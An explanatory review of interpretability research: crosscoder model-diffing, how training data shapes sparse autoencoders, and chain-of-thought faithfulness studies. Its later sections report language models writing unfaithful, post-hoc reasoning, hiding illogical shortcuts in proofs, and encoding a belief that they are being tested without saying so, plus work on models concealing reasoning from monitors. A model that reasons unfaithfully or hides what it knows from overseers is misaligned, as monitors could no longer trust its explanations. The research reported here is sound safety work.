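Two days after Anthropic's note, Krzyzanowski's team published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, using 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations. About 81 features were active at a time, and the reconstructions recovered about 95% of the loss in each model.

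The features fell into the same three groups Anthropic had found. About 225 appeared to belong only to the chat model and about 60 only to the base model, together less than 2% of the dictionary. Nearly all the shared features had closely matching directions in the two models, which suggests they have the same function in both.

The team looked at only a handful of features and published the most interesting. One chat-only feature activated at the end of a user's instruction, just before the answer. A base-only feature seemed to mark the beginning of an assistant's answer, and may have been an older representation that fine-tuning replaced. One reader suggested that fine-tuning might instead leave such a feature active all the time, so the crosscoder would absorb it into a constant and it would seem to have vanished from the chat model.

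Later work cast doubt on the chat-only group too. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to activate often and on unrelated things. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, including Nanda, traced part of the problem to the sparsity penalty in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

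The penalty can make a concept that is present but weak in the base model look as if fine-tuning had created it. In a simplified case, suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and its concept adds a vector of length β to the base model's activations. If the crosscoder gives the feature a base direction of length ℓ pointing the right way, the remaining error is (β − ℓ)² and the penalty is λℓ. Their sum is lowest at ℓ = β − λ/2, or at zero if β is less than λ/2, so a weak enough concept gets no base direction. A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into separate features for the two models.

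Minder and colleagues found that both problems were common in a standard crosscoder for the same two Gemma models. They reduced these problems by directly limiting the number of active features instead of using this penalty. The resulting crosscoder still had chat-only features, including several related to refusal, so fine-tuning seems to add some concepts. But the 225 features in the replication are better treated as candidates for chat-only features.

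### General text and chat data

The last post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), grew out of a problem Krzyzanowski found when he tried to express the refusal direction of Gemma-2 2B using an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of pretrained SAEs. It took many features, when ideally a few interpretable ones would have been enough.

The team investigated this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs with identical settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. One learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On the usual measures, each did somewhat better on its own kind of text:

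| SAE trained on | Tested on | Features active on average | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data | Chat data | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| General text | Chat data | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chat data | General text | 71 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| General text | General text | 63 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

On chat data, the two SAEs are only about one percentage point apart in loss recovered, but the chat SAE reconstructs the refusal direction much more accurately. The team measured this direction with 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, comparing the result from the model's real activations with those from each SAE's reconstructions. When the team tried to build the direction from a limited number of features, the general SAE needed more than 32 to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

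The chat SAE's features were also clearer. Two of the three that contributed most were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless requests. In the general SAE, one of the top three was often active at the end of an assistant's answer and another on line breaks in texts about chemistry. The general SAE had a feature for harm, but it responded to words like "bomb" wherever they appeared. The authors suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for a dedicated feature to help the SAE much, while writing about harmful things is common.

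The team then trained two more SAEs on Qwen's base model. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on general text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this purpose. This fits the first post's finding that SAEs often transfer between base and chat models. It also shows that an SAE can score well on average in that post's test and still lack an important feature.

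If a ready-made SAE lacks a feature for a concept, the reason may therefore be only that the concept was rare in the SAE's training text. The authors recommend training a specialized SAE when a general one fails on a safety-relevant task. This can take less data, since an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of user instructions alone still beat the general one on many of the tests. They had hoped to train SAEs once and reuse them for any question, but now thought this much less likely to work.

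The evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and data. Chance differences between SAEs can be large. In one test reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared 30% of their features. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap, because the type of SAE Krzyzanowski's team used was more stable than some others, and the advantage of chat data also appeared in the base-model comparison.

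### Second thoughts about SAEs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda and Conmy, published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. It compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations with labeled examples.

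The probe was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single SAE feature did much worse, and one using about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but fell behind the probe on new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data, much as the November post had suggested, closed only about half the gap. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar pattern for recognizing whether a question is answerable. Probes beat SAE features on familiar kinds of question, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to others.

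Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Nanda, wrote that SAEs had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to initial expectations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a specific safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and uses more complex methods only when those fail. Conmy also signed the post, but Krzyzanowski was not an author.

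SAEs still have a role alongside probes, which can find only what someone has already thought to label. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody was looking for. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe SAEs as a valuable tool and introduce a new variant.

Researchers now have alternative methods for this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

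Some researchers have gone back to single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in current models are understandable, so researchers can study a network without first breaking it down with an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also compared base and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Krzyzanowski's team had proposed something similar for refusal in Qwen and Gemma.

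Jack Lindsey, the first author of the crosscoder note, described a similar change of direction at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not yet well enough to be a main line of defense. Lindsey also sees a growing need for such tools, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

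## Whether written reasoning can be trusted

A language model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Developers train reasoning models, also called thinking models, to write a long chain of thought every time. Safety researchers want to monitor this text because anyone can read it, whereas finding features in activations takes special tools and much interpretation. If a model were planning to deceive its users, the plan might appear in its reasoning.

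Reading a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer only works if the reasoning is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. Faithful reasoning can contain mistakes, as long as the model really made them, and a correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning.

Most earlier tests involved tampering. Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to push models toward an answer, and found that the models' explanations did not mention this influence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They found that larger models were often less faithful than smaller ones, and that models were less faithful on easier versions of addition tasks.

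In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Krzyzanowski and his co-authors asked whether unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions that nobody has tampered with. He shares first authorship with Iván Arcuschin and Jett Janiak, and the other authors are Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy. The paper first came out in March 2025, and a heavily revised version appeared at ICML in 2026.

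### Opposite questions, same answer

The main test uses pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer. For example, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and separately whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*. The model tended to answer yes to both, with arguments that each looked sensible on their own. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages each time, but its page count for *The Great Hunt* changed. Seven of ten responses to the first question gave that book more than 800 pages, while all ten responses to the second gave it about 600.

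The authors call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. They think the model is biased toward Yes or No on certain types of question and then writes an argument to justify that answer. The argument is unfaithful because it never mentions the bias.

The latest version of the paper uses 4,834 pairs of questions about such things as book lengths, film release dates and the locations of towns. Each of 16 models answered every question ten times. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to satisfy

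|a₁ − a₂| ≥ 0.5 and |y − 0.5| ≥ 0.05

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of correct answers to the two questions, and y is the share of Yes answers across all questions of that type, half of which should be Yes. The model's worse result also had to be on the question whose right answer went against its leaning. If it leaned toward Yes on book lengths, for instance, only failures on questions with the answer No counted.

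The rates are far lower than in the first version:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs, first version | Unfaithful pairs, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not tested | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.4% | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 32.3% | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 26.6% | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.6% | 1.84% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.6% | 0.49% |
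| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 15.8% | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 64,000 tokens | 7.4% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning model) | not tested | 0.14% |

Most of the drop probably comes from better questions. The first version compared neighboring items in a sorted list, so many comparisons were close, and the researchers acknowledged that many of the flagged pairs were ambiguous. They later required a minimum gap between the two values and at least two sources for each, and used a language model to remove ambiguous questions. They also raised the required difference in accuracy from 20 to 50 percentage points, but this seems to matter less, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate would still be only 2.5% with a threshold of 40 points.

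Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more faithful when allowed to think, but more thinking was not always better. Its rate of unfaithfulness was 0.04%, or two pairs, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 0.25% with a limit of 64,000. With the lower limit, it gave at least one response without a clear answer on 27% of questions, compared with 6.5% with the higher limit.

The Llama base model showed the behavior at a higher rate than the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that chat training is not the main cause, and the behavior cannot come only from training a model to please its users.

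### Noise, ambiguity and missing knowledge

The main objection is that contradictory answers may reflect noise or confusion rather than a hidden reason. A model that lacks the facts has to guess, and its guesses may conflict.

One of the paper's examples seems open to this objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, said that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* in 25 of 25 responses, and that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal* in 23 of 25. When the team asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave dates from 1987 to 2013, so it evidently didn't know. Independent guesses should have produced a mixture of Yes and No, but it said Yes 48 times out of 50. The model acknowledged its uncertainty in about a third of its thinking, but never in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) deals with this kind of gap between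 thinking and answers in open-weight reasoning models.

To test for noise, the researchers took eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness and collected 100 responses to each question in those models' unfaithful pairs. On average, 77% of the pairs still met the criteria for unfaithfulness. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% across different randomness settings.

Ambiguity is harder to rule out for the models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. One author checked 200 pairs from the final set without seeing the filter's verdict and judged 2% ambiguous, while a second annotator judged 1.5% ambiguous. As the authors say, this cannot explain a rate of 13%. However, nine of the 16 models have rates below 2%, so a few unclear questions could account for much of their unfaithfulness. On a stricter set of questions about locations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful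 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini still had 9%. Allowing models to answer "N/A" reduced ChatGPT-4o's rate from 0.49% to 0.06% but left GPT-4o-mini's at 12.8%.

The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those facts. The team argues against this explanation by pointing to pairs in which the facts stayed the same but the argument changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to say that a place in Argentina was south of a river in India, because they are on different continents. When the team reversed the question, the model compared their latitudes. In the typical model, 18% of unfaithful pairs involved a changed argument without changed facts. This figure is uncertain, because the language model that sorted the pairs often classified changed arguments differently from human annotators. About half of the pairs involved only changed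 facts, and different recall could explain at least some of those.

Some unfaithful pairs look more like slips than rationalizations. In 94% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithful pairs, the labeling model marked at least one response as having correct reasoning but a final Yes or No that contradicted it. The labeling model applied this label more freely than the human annotators did, but also caught some cases they had missed. A careful reader could notice such a contradiction without seeing the reversed question.

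The most direct evidence for a hidden leaning comes from linear probes that the team trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, recorded as the model processed the question and before it wrote any reasoning. The best probe explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model answered Yes to different types of question, including types absent from the probe's training data. The leaning is therefore partly present before the reasoning starts. The team has not yet tested whether changing these activations changes the answers, so it has not shown that the leaning causes them. It describes its evidence for rationalization as preliminary.

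### Shortcuts in hard mathematics

The second test uses problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. The researchers looked for unfaithful shortcuts, in which a model makes a clearly illogical step, presents it as sound and still gets the right answer. They chose 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only solutions that reached the right answer. A language model identified the steps that each solution depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The researchers checked every flagged response by hand.

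In one problem from 2024, the task is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upward, though it had shown no such examination.

Thinking reduced the rate of shortcuts for all three developers tested:

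| Developer | Correct solutions with a shortcut, without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen (72B IT and QwQ 32B Preview) | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3.7% | 1.2% |

These rates are based on few cases. Anthropic's 18.8%, for example, is 13 of 69 correct solutions.

To test whether the models could recognize the bad steps as illogical, the authors asked them to judge their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcut steps, along with 88 of about 1,240 others, so it can usually recognize such an error, though it may not have done so while writing the solution. The authors also had it retry the problems where it had taken confirmed shortcuts, and 17 of 26 new attempts contained one. Only five of those 17 reached the right answer, so many shortcuts may be ordinary failures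 to solve the problem.

Krzyzanowski studied a third kind of unfaithfulness, restoration errors, in which a model makes a mistake and later corrects it without saying so. According to the paper's contribution statement, he found its first evidence of these errors, ran experiments on them and helped write the paper. Arcuschin and Janiak worked on the paired questions, and Conmy led the work on shortcuts.

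In one problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140 and reached the right answer. On a large set of high-school competition problems, between 0.4% and 2.1% of correct solutions had errors of this kind, depending on the model. The first version of the paper presented this as some evidence of unfaithfulness. The latest version moves it to an appendix as a negative result, because the problems were public before the models were trained and the models had probably memorized some answers. The written steps could still be unfaithful when a model remembers the answer, but such cases reveal little about how it reasons on a new problem.

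### Evidence from other studies

Other researchers also found that reasoning models are more faithful, though still not reliable. *Inference-Time-Compute: More Faithful? A Research Note* reports that two early reasoning models, from Qwen and Google, were significantly more likely than traditional models to mention planted cues that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a follow-up that also covered DeepSeek R1 and reached the same conclusion, but notes that the follow-up tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. In a 2025 experiment that the Canadian AI institute Amii describes in *Unreliable narrators*, Chen and colleagues also planted small hints in prompts. They state the result in their paper's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

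*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found many more cases without planted hints, using Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. In some of them, the written reasoning leaves out so much that a reader could not predict what the model would do, even though the reasoning is not false. Interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone for this model either, perhaps because the written reasoning already made the transcript more informative.

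Training may help. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Hase and Potts that uses reversed questions much like theirs and makes monitoring 35 percentage points more accurate. They also cite fine-tuning by Turpin and colleagues that teaches models to admit when they exploit a flaw in their task. This reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%.

Researchers disagree about how much unfaithfulness matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Arcuschin, argue that written reasoning can mislead and is not enough to establish trust. In *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) accepts that written reasoning is not always faithful but thinks people conclude too much from this, arguing that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems and provide less detail.

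The ICML paper argues that most written reasoning is faithful and worth monitoring, but that it is better for catching bad answers than for certifying good ones. The results support this. A reader who finds an invalid step has a reason to reject the answer, but anyone who saw only one of the two questions would have thought the argument about page counts was sound. The rates may not apply to current systems, since all the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

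### Poseidon Research

Two of the paper's three first authors, Arcuschin and Krzyzanowski, are now at Poseidon Research. Arcuschin's homepage, which gives his name as Arcuschin Moreno, lists him as Lead Research Scientist at the lab. MATS lists Krzyzanowski there too, but neither MATS nor the paper gives his title, so his role is unclear. His MATS biography describes him as an independent researcher working on interpretability and training process transparency, so it may have been written before he joined the lab.

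In its job advertisement, Poseidon Research says it aims to make advanced AI "transparent, trustworthy, and governable". It studies how models might conceal their reasoning, including in text that looks ordinary, and builds open-source tools for monitoring them. The advertised job is a one-year engineering contract funded by a charitable research grant. Poseidon does not name the funder or say how it pays for its other work.

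Poseidon also says Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have cited its research, without naming any papers. MATS supported the research behind the chain-of-thought paper, which Arcuschin says received more than 140 citations in a year.

### The argument of *Resisting Reality*

Krzyzanowski's January 2026 essay, *Resisting Reality*, is about human reasoning. He argues that a theorem establishes only what follows from its assumptions, so someone told that something is impossible should ask which assumptions make it impossible and whether they hold in the case at hand. One example is his own design that got around the CAP theorem by accepting a short delay.

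He also suggests checking whether the goal is the right one. Traders who optimize only for prediction and profit may reason correctly and still lose something their goal leaves out. But he warns against using any of this as an excuse for wishful thinking, because one has to either find an assumption that fails or accept the conclusion.

A commenter agreed with most of the steps but objected that they amount to resisting people who present the mathematics incorrectly, not resisting mathematics. The objection applies more to the essay's title and rhetoric than to its advice, since Krzyzanowski says that a theorem cannot be false. Another commenter gave an example from computing. No program can tell whether every possible program will stop, but it is possible to do so for many useful programs, or to set a time limit that forces any program to stop.
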